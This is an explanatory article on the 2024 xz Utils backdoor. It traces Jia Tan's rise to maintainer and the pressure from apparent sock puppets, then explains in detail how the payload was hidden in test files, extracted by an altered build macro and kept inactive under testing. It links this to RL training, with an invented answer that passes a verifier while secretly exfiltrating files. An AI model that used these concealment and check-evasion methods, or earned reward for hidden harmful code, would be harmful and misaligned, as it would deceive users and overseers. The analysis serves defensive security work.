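# The xz Utils backdoor as a precedent for malicious changes that pass every check

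## How XZ Utils is built, tested and released, and what a training environment checks

XZ Utils is free data-compression software that comes with most Linux systems. In February 2024 one of its two maintainers, who went by the name Jia Tan, published a release containing a backdoor, a hidden function that gives its author access to a machine when a secret condition holds. The project's tests did not catch it, and the code that triggered it bypassed review because it was only in the published release, not in the shared repository where the project keeps its source files. A developer outside the project found the backdoor five weeks later. Companies that train AI models rely on checks in a similar way. They let a model attempt many tasks, have a program score each attempt, and adjust the model toward the attempts that scored well, so a fault that the scoring program never examines can end up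 in the model.

### What XZ Utils does and who depends on it

XZ Utils consists mainly of xz, a command that compresses and decompresses files, and liblzma, a library that other programs load to do the same. Lasse Collin started the project and leads it. According to its README, typical files come out about 30 percent smaller than with gzip, an older and very common tool. Compression is slow and can take hundreds of megabytes of memory, but decompression is fast. This suits software distributors, who compress a file once for many people to decompress.

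Linux distributions such as Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu are complete operating systems that a company or a group of volunteers assembles from thousands of separate projects. Several distributions compress their own packages with xz, and they also use it regularly to unpack the source code of the other software they carry, as Malka (2025) points out in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*. A smaller relative, XZ Embedded, has been in the Linux kernel since 2010. XZ Utils is small for such a widely used package. Debian's copy of version 5.8.2 has about 34,500 lines of C and 6,800 lines of shell script. Part of that script builds and tests the package, and code that builds a program can also alter it.

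### From repository to installed program

XZ Utils keeps its files in a repository, a store of every past version of each file, managed with the program Git. Each recorded change is a commit, with a date, a message and an author's name. The name alone is weak evidence of who made the change, because Collin and Tan sometimes recorded a commit under the other's name by agreement, as Collin explained in his review notes on Tukaani, the project's site. Maintainers have the right to accept changes into the repository and publish releases. Everyone else sends in proposed changes, called patches, for a maintainer to merge or refuse.

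To make a release, the maintainer gives the current state of the code a version number and publishes the source files as one archive, the release tarball. XZ Utils version numbers have three parts, as in 5.6.1. An even middle number marks a stable release, and an odd one marks a trial version.

The repository for version 5.8.1 mostly holds files that a programmer would write by hand, namely C code, documentation and short build templates. An ordinary machine cannot build from the templates alone, so the maintainer runs autogen.sh, which calls the Autotools, a set of programs from the GNU free-software project that write build scripts. Their main product is configure, a very long shell script. Another command, make mydist, packs the source files and the generated files into the tarball, which Collin signs with his private key. He signed 5.8.1 on 3 April 2025. Anyone with his public key can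 use the signature to confirm who made the archive, but not what it contains. Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* works through an example of this check with Debian's copy.

A Debian packager renames the tarball xz-utils_5.8.1.orig.tar.xz. Debian's *Building the package* describes such a file as the original archive with only its name changed. The packager then follows the steps that GNU's *Basic Installation* lists for nearly any package of this kind. Running configure checks the machine for things such as its compiler and writes a Makefile, a set of build instructions for that machine. The command make uses the Makefile to compile the program. Then make check runs the package's own tests, which GNU lists as optional, and make install copies the finished files into place. A packager copies them into a holding directory instead. The contents of that directory become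 the binary package that users' machines download and unpack, so hardly any users handle the source code.

The configure script dates from 1991, when the programmer David MacKenzie got tired of adapting his Makefile by hand for 20 platforms, according to the manual for Automake, one of the Autotools (GNU, 2025). Packages ship the finished script so that people who only want to build a program don't have to install the tools that generated its build files, according to GNU's *Version Control*. GNU describes maintainers as split into "two clans" over whether to keep the generated files in the repository as well. XZ Utils leaves them out, so people have to run autogen.sh first if they build from Git but not if they build from the tarball.

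GNU concedes that this habit has a weakness. Developers who work from the repository test build scripts they generate themselves, while the public gets the scripts generated on the machine of whoever prepared the tarball. GNU has accidents in mind, such as one person's version of a tool producing faulty code that colleagues would have caught if they had used the same version. The Autotools also read macros, which are reusable pieces of build script, from .m4 files, and autogen.sh adds several of these files from other projects to XZ Utils each time it runs. Collin considers it correct for the repository to ignore such files.

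The repository and the tarball therefore differ even when nothing is wrong. After the attack, Collin checked Tan's tarballs for 5.2.12 and for 5.4.3 to 5.4.6 and found them clean. The release command had updated the translation files and generated the change log, and the other files from the repository matched. The PDFs were harder to check because each contains a timestamp and depends on the versions of the tools that made it. Collin could say only that they looked normal and had normal sizes.

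Collin had once caught a similar discrepancy before a release. The 5.4.5 tarballs recorded the wrong file owners and permissions. The simplest explanation is that Tan had run the standard `make dist` instead of the project's `make mydist`, though Tan would not admit it. Collin compared the archive with one he had built himself, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead.

According to Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), the code that triggered the backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 was in the release tarballs but never in the Git repository. The malicious files in the repository did no harm without it.

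One standard check, `make distcheck`, works on the tarball itself. It packs the archive, then tries the usual ways of building and installing from it in a temporary directory. GNU recommends running it before every release but warns that a package that passes may still have flaws. It catches files left out by mistake, but it would not catch a build script that does something extra alongside its normal work.

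### Test files and the other checks

A compression library also needs files that no reviewer can read as source. XZ Utils keeps a directory of small compressed files for testing its decompression code. Files whose names start with good- must decompress, those starting with bad- must produce an error, and those starting with unsupported- are undamaged but use features outside the current format. The damage in a bad- file has to be precise. For example, bad-1-check-crc32-2.xz differs from one of the good files only in the last byte of a checksum, and it helps test whether multithreaded decompression still detects the error.

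People made many of XZ Utils' test files by hand with a hex editor, a program for changing individual bytes, because a normal compressor would never write such files. XZ Utils' *xz, .lzma, and .lz Test Files* says that for these, "there is no better 'source code' than the files themselves". A few files come with instructions for recreating them. The ARM64 samples, for instance, include a generator program and the exact command to run.

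The test script picks up these files by name pattern, as Collin mentions in his notes at Tukaani, so adding a file to the directory also adds a test. The test is narrow because a bad- file passes whenever the decoder gives an error, and almost any random string of bytes causes one.

The test suite is a set of programs that run the package on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so it covers only the cases its developers thought of. Fuzzing goes further by feeding a program many random or slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. XZ Utils takes part in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. A fuzzer needs a visible failure, such as a crash, so it misses errors that don't cause one.

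Valgrind runs a program on a simulated processor and reports each invalid use of memory, even when nothing crashes. Compilers can build similar detectors, called sanitizers, into a program. These tools sometimes report errors in correct code. One checksum routine in liblzma reads memory in blocks of 16 bytes, which can take it up to 15 bytes past the end of the data. It ignores the extra bytes, and reading them cannot cause a fault. The maintainers turned off the address sanitizer for that routine, which Collin calls "obviously scary" and unfortunately necessary.

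In code review, a second person reads a change and accepts it, asks for something different or rejects it. Of these checks, only review can consider a change's purpose as well as its behaviour. It is limited by the reviewer's time and attention. Collin's notes on Tan's commits range from "OK" to a discussion of one loop condition, and he never reviewed anything in the .github directory.

### What a training environment is

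A training environment is a packaged set of tasks, tools and graders in which an AI model learns by trial and reward. The company that trains the model may write the environment itself or get it from someone else. In an invented example, the task is to write a Python function, is_stable(v), that returns True when v is the version number of a stable XZ Utils release. The tools are a text editor and a command line on an isolated machine. When the model signals that it has finished, a program called the verifier runs the function on "5.4.6", "5.5.2beta" and "5.6.1" and checks that the results are True, False and True. The verifier then returns the reward, which is 1 if all three results are right and 0 otherwise.

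The reward then changes the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the policy is this whole pattern of probabilities. If x is the task, y an answer, and θ stands for the model's internal numbers (its weights), the policy is π(y | x), and training looks for weights that make the average reward r as large as possible. The simplest rule for one step is

θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

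Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make answer y more likely, α sets the size of the step, and b is a baseline, often the average reward over several attempts at the same task. If the model makes eight attempts and three pass, the baseline is 3/8, so the direction for each passing answer is multiplied by +0.625 and the direction for each failing answer by −0.375. Over many tasks, the model learns to give more answers of the kind that passed. Practical methods add refinements, such as a limit on how far one step may move the weights.

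When a program can score the answers, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an emerging approach that considerably improves how language models reason about mathematics and programming. In both subjects, a program can often check whether an answer is right. Essays and advice are harder to score, so trainers commonly rely on people's ratings or on a second model that predicts them.

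A training environment's verifier does much the same work as `make check`, but failing answers change the model as well as passing ones, whereas a rejected patch leaves the repository unchanged. Passing answers can change the model without anyone reading them.

### A change that passes and a change that is safe

Three of the model's answers to the version-number task might look like this. The first splits the text at the dots and tests whether the second number is even, which is correct. The second looks only at the third character, which works for "5.4.6" but fails for a future "5.10.0", where that character is a 1. The third splits the text correctly and also, when v is "9.9.9", sends the contents of the user's home directory to an outside server. The verifier gives all three a reward of 1, and the update makes all three more likely.

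A change passes its checks if it gives the required result on every input the checks try, in the files they examine. It can still be unsafe, because it may do harm on other inputs or in the form people finally build and run, as ordinary bugs often show. For example, on 31 March 2026 XZ Utils (2026) announced a fix for a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, in the liblzma function lzma_index_append. The bug affected every version since 5.0.0.

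Versions up to 5.2.6 lacked a different overflow check in this function, and the project now has a test file for it. In August 2023 the maintainers added another check and a better test. The remaining bug occurred only when a program decoded an index with no entries and then appended one, which the maintainers consider unlikely in any real application.

Tests miss an accidental bug by chance, so more random testing may find it. An attacker who has read the tests can deliberately choose a trigger that the tests don't cover. If the trigger is a specific string of 16 random bytes, a random input has a 1 in 2^128 chance of matching it, or about 1 in 3 × 10^38. A fuzzer trying a billion inputs a second would take, on average, far longer than the age of the universe to find it.

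## How "Jia Tan" became a trusted maintainer between 2021 and 2024

Whoever used the name Jia Tan first wrote to the XZ Utils mailing list on 29 October 2021, more than two years before the release with the backdoor. The message contained a small patch adding an .editorconfig file, which sets rules such as indentation for programmers' text editors. A month later Tan sent a fix for a problem with reproducible builds, which should always produce the same program from the same source code. Both patches look harmless in hindsight, according to research!rsc's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a chronology of the public emails and commits. Lasse Collin, who was running the project alone, merged the first commit under Tan's email address on 7 February 2022. It added a routine safety check to two functions in liblzma.

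Tan's GitHub account, JiaT75, dates from 2021, and its first known change was to libarchive, a library for reading and writing archive files. The change added text to a warning message and replaced a function that filters risky characters out of printed text with one that doesn't. Boehs (2024), in *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*, calls the replacement deeply suspicious. The libarchive developers merged the change. James (2024) noted on a Fedora mailing list that the account had committed nothing to libarchive since November 2021.

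### The complaints of 2022

On 19 April 2022 Tan sent Collin another patch. Three days later, when Collin had already merged four of Tan's patches, a stranger called Jigar Kumar complained on the mailing list that patches "spend years" there. On 19 May another stranger, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised the same day for being slow. He wrote that Tan had been helping him off the list and might have a bigger role in future, and that something had to change because his resources were too limited.

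Kumar complained again on 27 May. On 7 June he told Ens that there would be no progress until there was a new maintainer, because the current maintainer had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he hadn't lost interest, but that his ability to care had been limited, mostly by "longterm mental health issues". He mentioned again that Tan might take on more, and reminded them that XZ was an unpaid hobby project.

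On 14 June Kumar accused Collin of choking his own repository. A week later Ens wrote that he was sorry about Collin's mental health but that the community "desires more", and proposed that Collin hand over maintenance of either the C or the Java version. On 22 June Kumar asked Tan why Tan couldn't commit the waiting patch. On 29 June Collin replied that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was under way.

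Collin raised the idea of a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, almost three weeks before Kumar first demanded a new maintainer. The complaints may have been a campaign to pressure Collin, but they probably sped up a decision he was already moving towards. His private conversations with Tan may have mattered more, but they are not public. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), the most detailed study of the project's records, had access to only part of the project's chat history and to none of the private messages.

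Many people suspect that Kumar and Ens were sock puppets, false identities that one person or group runs to look like independent voices. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* examined accounts involved that used Proton Mail, an encrypted email service that publishes a key for each address. The keys dated from the same day as the users' first posts or a few days before, but users can generate new keys, so the addresses may be older. According to research!rsc, the journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the addresses had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. Jones (2024), who works at the Linux company Red Hat, thought that "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen", a later participant, were almost certainly not real people's names.

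This evidence is good but circumstantial. Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between the accounts. They counted eight new people on the mailing list during the phase that began in February 2022, and six of them were active only in that phase, so it was not rare for an address to appear briefly and then disappear. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that the pattern fitted known uses of sock accounts but could also be coincidence. The wording and timing of the messages make coincidence hard to believe, but nobody has shown who wrote them.

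### From contributor to maintainer

By September 2022, Tan was telling the mailing list what the next release, 5.4.0, would contain. Tan joined the project's GitHub organisation on 28 October. In November, Collin changed the address for bug reports from his own to one that reached them both, and named Tan as a maintainer in the README. On 30 December, Tan merged a batch of commits straight into the repository, which is the earliest firm evidence of commit access that research!rsc found.

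The date of Tan's first release is less clear. The same chronology gives 18 March 2023, for version 5.4.2, and Przymus and Durieux give December 2022. Collin corrected this in his notes at Tukaani, writing that Tan signed the 5.4.2 tag, the label that marks a version in the repository, but that Collin built and signed the tarball. Tan's own tarballs started with 5.2.12 and 5.4.3. So for a time Tan could declare a version finished while Collin still made the archive that distributors downloaded.

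During 2023 Tan took over much of the project's daily work, including announcements, translations and answers to users' questions. Tan also became the contact for bugs found by Google's fuzzing service. In June "Hans Jansen" contributed patches that added a way to choose a function when the program starts, a mechanism the attack later relied on. On 19 January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to GitHub's hosting service, which gave Tan control of it.

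Sources disagree about how much of the project's GitHub presence Tan owned. Przymus and Durieux write that Tan created the GitHub organisation in December 2022 and put Tan's email address into the form for reporting problems, but in the chronology Tan joined the organisation in October. According to Tukaani, only Collin ever had access to the main tukaani.org site and its own copy of the repositories. Tan controlled things hosted on GitHub, including the subdomain xz.tukaani.org, which Collin deleted after the attack.

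Collin trusted Tan until the backdoor was discovered. On 20 March 2024, nine days before the public warning, he proposed listing Tan alongside himself as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel.

### What Collin found in Tan's work

After the discovery, Collin reviewed each of Tan's commits. He published a first draft of his notes on 15 April 2024 and version 1.0 on 29 May. In the notes, which are on the Tukaani site, he usually wrote only "OK". His longer comments mostly describe ordinary faults, such as a test that leaked memory and a copy-and-paste error that broke the detection of one compiler. A change from January 2023 introduced a bug that Collin spotted in November, and fixing it took several attempts because their first idea was slightly wrong. He reverted one commit a few days after it went in because he didn't like it.

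Collin had asked for some of the commits that looked most suspicious from outside. In February 2024, just before the backdoored release, two commits under Tan's name changed more than 900 lines of the decoder. Collin had requested these changes, and the original versions were from April 2023. He made small corrections and committed them in Tan's name by agreement. People also speculated about a commit that shortened the project's instructions for reporting security bugs, but Collin had already asked Tan to simplify similar documents, so this one seemed reasonable to him.

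Collin also accepted some additions to the library's public interface that he considered useless, because Tan "kept insisting on them", and gave in over some tests that used the library's internal files. Neither change did technical harm. They show that Tan could wear Collin down on small matters, although plenty of honest volunteers are just as stubborn.

Przymus and Durieux count eight commits with malicious code, all from 2024. Collin says he would have had to drop the same number to purge the malicious files from the main branch. defected's *The XZ Utils backdoor*, the manual for a tool that looks for anomalies in commit logs, lists 449 commits by Tan in the repository, so under 2 percent were malicious. By line count, most of Tan's work was documentation and translation, which is easy to keep up every week and rarely gets a close reading. Tan also reviewed other people's code reasonably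 well, including some difficult changes.

*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) compares Tan's changes with Collin's from January 2022 to June 2024. Tan changed about 132 lines per file on average and Collin about 47, and Tan's largest changes came around the time of the backdoor. The researchers take this as a sign that monitoring could flag an attacker. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because translations and new tests tend to come in large blocks, and the February 2024 changes include decoder work that Collin had requested. It also covers only one attacker, and the researchers knew from the start that it was Tan.

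### What a long good record is worth

Collin had to judge Tan largely on the work, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can tell us how far the work could have helped him. Let A be the hypothesis that a newcomer is a patient attacker, who intends to do honest work for years before striking. Let H be the hypothesis that the newcomer is honest, and R the record of two years of good commits. Then

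P(A | R) / P(H | R) = P(A) / P(H) × P(R | A) / P(R | H)

The left side is the odds that the contributor is an attacker, given the record, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing it. The last fraction is the probability that an attacker would produce such a record divided by the probability that an honest contributor would. If a patient attacker's commits look just like an honest contributor's, that fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however long the record gets.

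Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 newcomers offer to help projects like XZ Utils and, for now, that they all stay for two years. Half of the honest newcomers and half of the patient attackers write code as good as Tan's. The third group is attackers who insert something harmful in their first year, which spoils their record.

| Newcomers | At the start | With a good two-year record |
|---|---|---|
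| Honest | 99,900 | 49,950 |
| Attackers who strike in the first year | 90 | 0 |
| Patient attackers | 10 | 5 |

The chance that a newcomer is any kind of attacker starts at 1 in 1,000 and falls to about 1 in 10,000 among those with a good record. The whole drop comes from excluding attackers who can't do the work or who act early, such as thieves who want a quick return and vandals who get bored. The chance that someone is a patient attacker is about 1 in 10,000 both at the start and at the end. A good record does show competence, since half the honest newcomers didn't reach the standard, and having to build one makes an attack more work.

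Assuming that everyone stays makes a good record look more reassuring than it is, because many open-source contributors leave. Of the 24 developers whom Przymus and Durieux found active on xz from June 2023 until the attack's final phase, only four had been active in the phase before. Suppose 5 percent of honest newcomers last two years, while half of the patient attackers do because their plan depends on it. That would leave about 2,500 honest contributors and 2.5 patient attackers with the necessary skill, or 1 attacker for every 1,000 honest contributors. After two years of steady good work, a contributor would then be ten times as likely to be a patient attacker as at the start. The true figures are unknown, but staying doesn't necessarily count in a contributor's favour.

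The libarchive change barely alters the probability that Jia Tan was an attacker. If attackers were twice as likely as honest programmers to swap in an unsafe print function, the change would double a very small probability. The emails were more useful evidence. If strangers with brand-new addresses campaign for 1 honest contributor in 1,000 and 1 patient attacker in 2, such a campaign multiplies the odds of an attacker by 500, which raises a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3. To use this evidence, Collin would have had to notice that the addresses were new, and a tired volunteer answering complaints has little reason to check.

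It would help to have evidence that an honest person can supply more easily than an attacker. A commenter on the Linux news site LWN (2024) pointed out that an almost unknown developer leads zlib-ng, another widely used compression library. The commenter knew and trusted the developer, but asked how people who didn't could tell that developer from Jia Tan. NetBSD, a free operating system, partly addresses this by requiring prospective developers to meet an existing one in person and have that person sign their cryptographic key, as one of its developers explained at bentsukun.ch (2024). The same developer saw nothing abnormal in Tan's interactions, because strangers offer patches all the time and many never meet the people they work with. A meeting wouldn't stop an agency that can send a real employee, but it would be hard for someone who depends on a false name.

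### Who was behind the account

FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026) reported in July 2026 that nobody had publicly identified Jia Tan.

Many commentators suspect that a government was behind the attack. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (Schneier on Security, 2024) calls it a nation-state attack, and Fortune (2024) describes it as probably state-sponsored. The argument is that the attack took patience and skill, and few criminals would do more than two years of unpaid maintenance before seeing any return. This inference is reasonable, but it is based on the style of the attack, not on any trace leading to a government. The administrator whom The Intercept interviewed saw no indication whether the attacker was a state, a hacking group, a rogue developer or some combination.

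The person who sent the first patch in 2021 may not have been planning the attack at that point. Andres Freund, the developer who discovered the backdoor, wrote that Tan was probably either directly involved or the victim of a severe compromise. He doubted a compromise, because Tan had publicly discussed supposed fixes for the problems that the backdoor caused. Still, the public record doesn't rule out that somebody bought, pressured or replaced an honest contributor along the way.

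Much of the effort to identify Tan focused on time zones. Each Git commit records a time and its offset from UTC, the world's reference time. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, the programmer Alejandro Colomar (April 2024) counted 676 commits by Tan at UTC+8, which covers China and several of its neighbours, 10 at UTC+3 and 4 at UTC+2. The UTC+2 commits were all from winter and the UTC+3 commits all from summer, which fits a country with daylight saving time and excludes Moscow. Colomar suggested that Tan might live in China and occasionally travel to an intelligence agency in Israel, and he considered the UTC+2 and UTC+3 commits especially suspect.

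In the same thread, Joey Hess (2024) pointed out that in many of those commits Tan was the author but Collin was the committer, the person who recorded the change. UTC+2 and UTC+3 were Collin's usual UTC offsets. Two days after his first message, Colomar found that another set of odd dates came from a Git option that copies the author's time into the committer's field, and he called them "a red herring". Jacob Bachmeyer replied that the red herring had already received quite a bit of press.

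Collin's own explanations at Tukaani are just as mundane. He mentions commits that the two maintainers recorded under each other's names, and a Git command that rewrites a series of commits and can reset their dates. He also thought that Tan might have used the option that Colomar found. Collin had requested the two large decoder changes that Colomar singled out, and had committed them himself. Odd offsets are also a poor general sign of guilt, since defected marks Collin as suspicious as well as Tan, with 36 changes of time zone to Tan's 14.

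The hour of Tan's commits is harder to dismiss as a clue to location, because it doesn't depend on the declared time zone offset. Ignoring the offsets, Bachmeyer found that about 85 percent of the commits fell in the five hours after noon UTC, or 91 percent with 2024 excluded. He called this a weak indicator, and those hours are consistent with several locations.

| Time zone | Noon to 17:00 UTC in local time | Places |
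|---|---|---|
| UTC+8 | 20:00 to 01:00 | China, western Australia |
| UTC+3 | 15:00 to 20:00 | Moscow; Israel in summer |
| UTC+2 | 14:00 to 19:00 | Eastern Europe in winter |
| UTC−3 | 09:00 to 14:00 | Eastern South America |
| UTC−4 | 08:00 to 13:00 | US East Coast in summer |

Bachmeyer thought the pattern best matched an office day at UTC−3, but he considered such an operation unlikely to be based in or near that zone. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) noted that noon UTC is 8 in the morning on the US East Coast. The Daily Parker's *The Internet runs on Doug's code, and Doug just got pwned* (2024) summarises an analysis by Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger, who concluded that Tan had tried to falsify the time zone and was probably in UTC+2 or UTC+3. They also noticed that Tan seemed to avoid working on eastern European holidays. Bachmeyer doubted the Israeli theory because Tan often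 worked on Friday nights and mostly took Sundays off.

All of these readings are consistent with an ordinary volunteer in East Asia who programs in the evening after work. Tan also had a practical reason to be online in those hours, wherever Tan lived, because they were Collin's afternoon. An attacker who planned this carefully could have picked the hours on purpose. The list's moderator, who goes by Solar Designer, pointed out that time zones can be faked and doubted that knowing Tan's country would help protect other projects.

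Welsh and colleagues suggest that two people might have shared the Jia Tan account. They measured features such as sentence length, punctuation and tone in Tan's GitHub comments and used a clustering program to sort the comments, which separated best into two groups. One group dominated in early 2023, the other took over from the middle of that year, and the first returned in early 2024. But this kind of program always divides the data into as many groups as it is told to, with a minimum of two. One person who writes cheerfully about new features and curtly about bug reports could produce the same result.

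### Similar approaches to other projects

On 15 April 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects, published a joint warning. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a series of emails to OpenJS with similar wording, different names and overlapping GitHub-associated addresses. The senders urged OpenJS to update one of its popular projects to "address any critical vulnerabilities" but didn't name any. They also wanted to become maintainers, although they had done little for the project. OpenJS gave none of them access. Its staff recognised a similar pattern in two popular JavaScript projects that it doesn't host, and reported their concerns to OpenJS leaders and to the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA.

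Ginn and Arasaratnam wrote that xz "may not be an isolated incident". Fortune reported this as a stronger warning, that it probably wasn't a one-off. Ginn and Arasaratnam published no evidence that the same people were behind the emails and the xz attack, and the senders' intentions remain unproven. Their approach was also much cruder than Tan's, because they asked for access after doing hardly any work. A project that insists on a long record would have refused them, but Tan had such a record.

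Their list of warning signs fits the xz emails better than Tan's commits. It includes friendly but persistent pressure on a maintainer, endorsements from unknown accounts, false urgency, and files that people can't read. They also advise maintainers to notice how an exchange makes them feel, because messages that leave someone feeling inadequate, as Kumar's and Ens's could have, may be part of an attack. Their other recommendations include two-factor login, a second reviewer for every change, and periodic checks of who has access and whether anyone has met them. They concede that these measures "will not thwart a persistent social engineering attack".

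## How the backdoor was hidden in test files and assembled during the build

By early 2024 Tan could add files to the XZ Utils repository and publish its release tarballs, and the attack depended on both. The payload was an object file, a piece of compiled machine code that a build combines with others to make a program or library. An object file without source code would have looked suspicious in the repository, according to *The xz attack shell script* (2024), a line-by-line reading of the build scripts. So Tan compressed and encrypted it and hid it in a file disguised as a test input. A second test file held a script to extract it, and an altered build file, included only in the tarballs, started that script.

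### Two test files and a build file

Tan committed the test files bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz and good-large_compressed.lzma on 23 February 2024, the day before releasing version 5.6.0. The README entry accurately described the bad- file as three compressed streams in a row, with corrupt data in the middle one. The outer streams contain little more than the words Hello and World between hash signs. The middle stream was a compressed shell script in which Tan had swapped the byte values for tabs with those for spaces, and hyphens with underscores. A decompressor reports an error there, but swapping the bytes back lets it decompress to the script.

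The good- file decompresses without errors. Its contents alternate between 1,024 bytes of filler, beginning with a long run of the letter A, and 2,048 bytes that look random. Mixing data that compresses well with data that doesn't is a sensible way to test a compressor, so the layout would not have seemed strange.

The build file was build-to-host.m4, a macro file that many projects copy from GNU's shared code. On 15 February Tan had added its name to .gitignore, the list of files that Git leaves out of a repository. Collin's notes at Tukaani identify the modified file as the backdoor's trigger. In the tarballs for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 it differs from the genuine one by a few dozen lines. Tan updated the copyright year and raised the serial number, which the Autotools use to tell which of two copies is newer, from 3 to 30. Tan also preceded the line that begins the attack with a comment about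 searching for Automake macros.

GitHub automatically packages the repository's files for each release, and maintainers can also upload their own archives. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) finds the altered file only in the four signed archives that Tan uploaded. *XZ backdoor story*, on the security company Kaspersky's research site Securelist, instead traces the file to downloads through xz.tukaani.org, the subdomain that Tan controlled. Both accounts agree with Freund's (2024) public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that GitHub's automatic "source code" downloads were harmless.

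### From the marker to the linked library

When a packager runs configure, the altered code searches the source tree for a line that ends in four hash signs, five letters or digits, and four more hash signs. Only bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz has one, the World line at its end, so the build file doesn't need to name the test file. It doesn't name the decompression program either, because the code takes the command "xz" from the test file's extension. The code then swaps the bytes back, decompresses the repaired file and passes the output to the shell, which ignores the Hello and World lines because a hash sign starts a comment.

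The script between those lines decompresses the good- file and removes the filler. In version 5.6.0 this leaves sixteen blocks of 2,048 bytes and a last one of 724, or 33,492 bytes in all. The script then drops the first 31,264 bytes and keeps the remaining 2,228, as the programmer Gynvael Coldwind explains in an analysis that Solar Designer (2024) posted in the thread Freund had started. The sizes fit this reading, since about two kilobytes is enough for a compressed script and the first 31 kilobytes hold the compressed object file. Securelist mistakenly writes that the script keeps the last 31,265 bytes, and *The xz attack shell script* makes the same mistake about this step in 5.6.1.

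The remaining bytes are still unreadable because Tan replaced every byte value with another according to a fixed table. The script reverses the replacement, decompresses the result and runs it as a second, much longer script. This second script adds the backdoor to the build and runs twice.

On its first run, during configure, the second script edits the Makefile for liblzma. The new lines are scattered through the file and use names that resemble Automake's own. One of them, am__test_dir, looks like the name of a directory but holds the path of the bad- file. Together, the new lines cause make to once again repair the bad- file, extract both scripts and run the second one just before it links liblzma.

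The second run finds the compiled versions of two checksum source files, crc32_fast.c and crc64_fast.c, which shows that the build has reached make. It now uses all 33,492 bytes from the good- file. It decrypts them with a variation on RC4, an old cipher, written in awk, a text-processing language that practically every Linux system has. After another decompression, it cuts the output to length and saves the object file, which is 88,792 bytes long in 5.6.0 and 88,664 in 5.6.1. The file is named liblzma_la-crc64-fast.o, while the genuine object is liblzma_la-crc64_fast.o, with an underscore instead of the last hyphen.

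The script still has to make liblzma use the new object. It edits a copy of `crc64_fast.c` and passes it to the compiler without saving it. The original code calls a standard function, `__get_cpuid`, to check which instructions the processor supports. The edited code calls `_get_cpuid`, with one underscore fewer, which the malicious object supplies. The compiler merges the edited code with the malicious object and records the genuine source file's name in the debugging information.

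The script then links the library once as a trial, deletes the result and its own backup copies, and lets make link the library as usual. If a step fails, the script restores the original objects and hides most error messages, so the packager would usually get a clean, working library and have no reason to look further. After a successful build, liblzma's C code on disk contains nothing malicious.

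### Why neither part worked alone

A build from Git used the genuine build-to-host.m4, so it never ran the code hidden in the two test files. The altered build file was also harmless by itself, because if its search didn't find the marker, it set its hidden command to an empty string and ran nothing.

This arrangement also split the evidence between two groups. Anyone following commits on GitHub saw two test files with a plausible description. A packager who opened the tarball saw one more macro file among many generated ones, with no machine code, network address or mention of a test file in it. To see the attack, someone had to compare the macro file with GNU's original or run its commands and inspect the output, either of which is easy for a person who already suspects the file.

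The build could combine the two parts on the packager's machine because the tarball contained both and the build could read everything in it. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) attributes the attack's success to this lack of isolation between phases. Compiling liblzma doesn't require test data, so the build could have run without access to the test directory, which would have prevented it from extracting the object.

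### The update mechanism in 5.6.1

The weakness of the design was that any change to the payload meant changing a test file. Tan had to do this almost at once because the first object made wrong assumptions about memory layout, which caused Valgrind errors and some crashes. On 9 March Tan replaced both files and released 5.6.1. Tan explained in the commit message that the originals had used random data from Tan's own machine, and that the new ones used a constant seed so that others could recreate them, but this excuse would have sounded odd a second time.

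Version 5.6.1 added a way to update the attack. The second script gained two searches of the test directory, one for its run during configure and one for its run during make. Each search looks for a file containing two short, meaningless strings, takes the bytes between them, undoes a byte replacement like the earlier one, decompresses the result and runs it as a script. Tan could then have changed what the attack did on every packager's machine by committing one new test file, without editing the two old files or the build file. Adding test files is routine in a compression project, unlike repeatedly changing a supposedly fixed sample.

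Neither 5.6.0 nor 5.6.1 contains a file with any of these strings, so Tan never used the mechanism, and nobody knows what the next update would have contained.

The other changes in 5.6.1 look more hurried. The first hidden script gained a check, repeated five times in a row, that makes it quit if the system isn't Linux. The second script has a similar check, but Tan left out the spaces around an equals sign, so the check has no effect. Freund also found that Tan had removed function names from the object, which made it harder to analyse.

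### When the backdoor stayed inactive

The scripts and the object both checked where they were running. The table sets out the main conditions.

| Stage | What the backdoor required | Where it stayed inactive | What this helped it avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Linux on an x86-64 processor | Other processors and systems | Failed builds, because the object is x86-64 machine code |
| Build | The GCC compiler and the GNU linker | Clang and other build tools | Errors from tools that the scripts didn't suit |
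| Build | Indirect functions and a shared library | Builds with either option off | A backdoored library whose payload could never start |
| Build | Expected lines in the source files and Makefile | Builds with modified files | A partial edit that broke the build |
| Build | A Debian or RPM package build | Someone building the same tarball by hand | Developers and investigators |
| Running | The program is /usr/sbin/sshd | Other programs that load liblzma | Side effects in many programs at once |
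| Running | The TERM setting is absent | A server started from a terminal | An administrator testing by hand |
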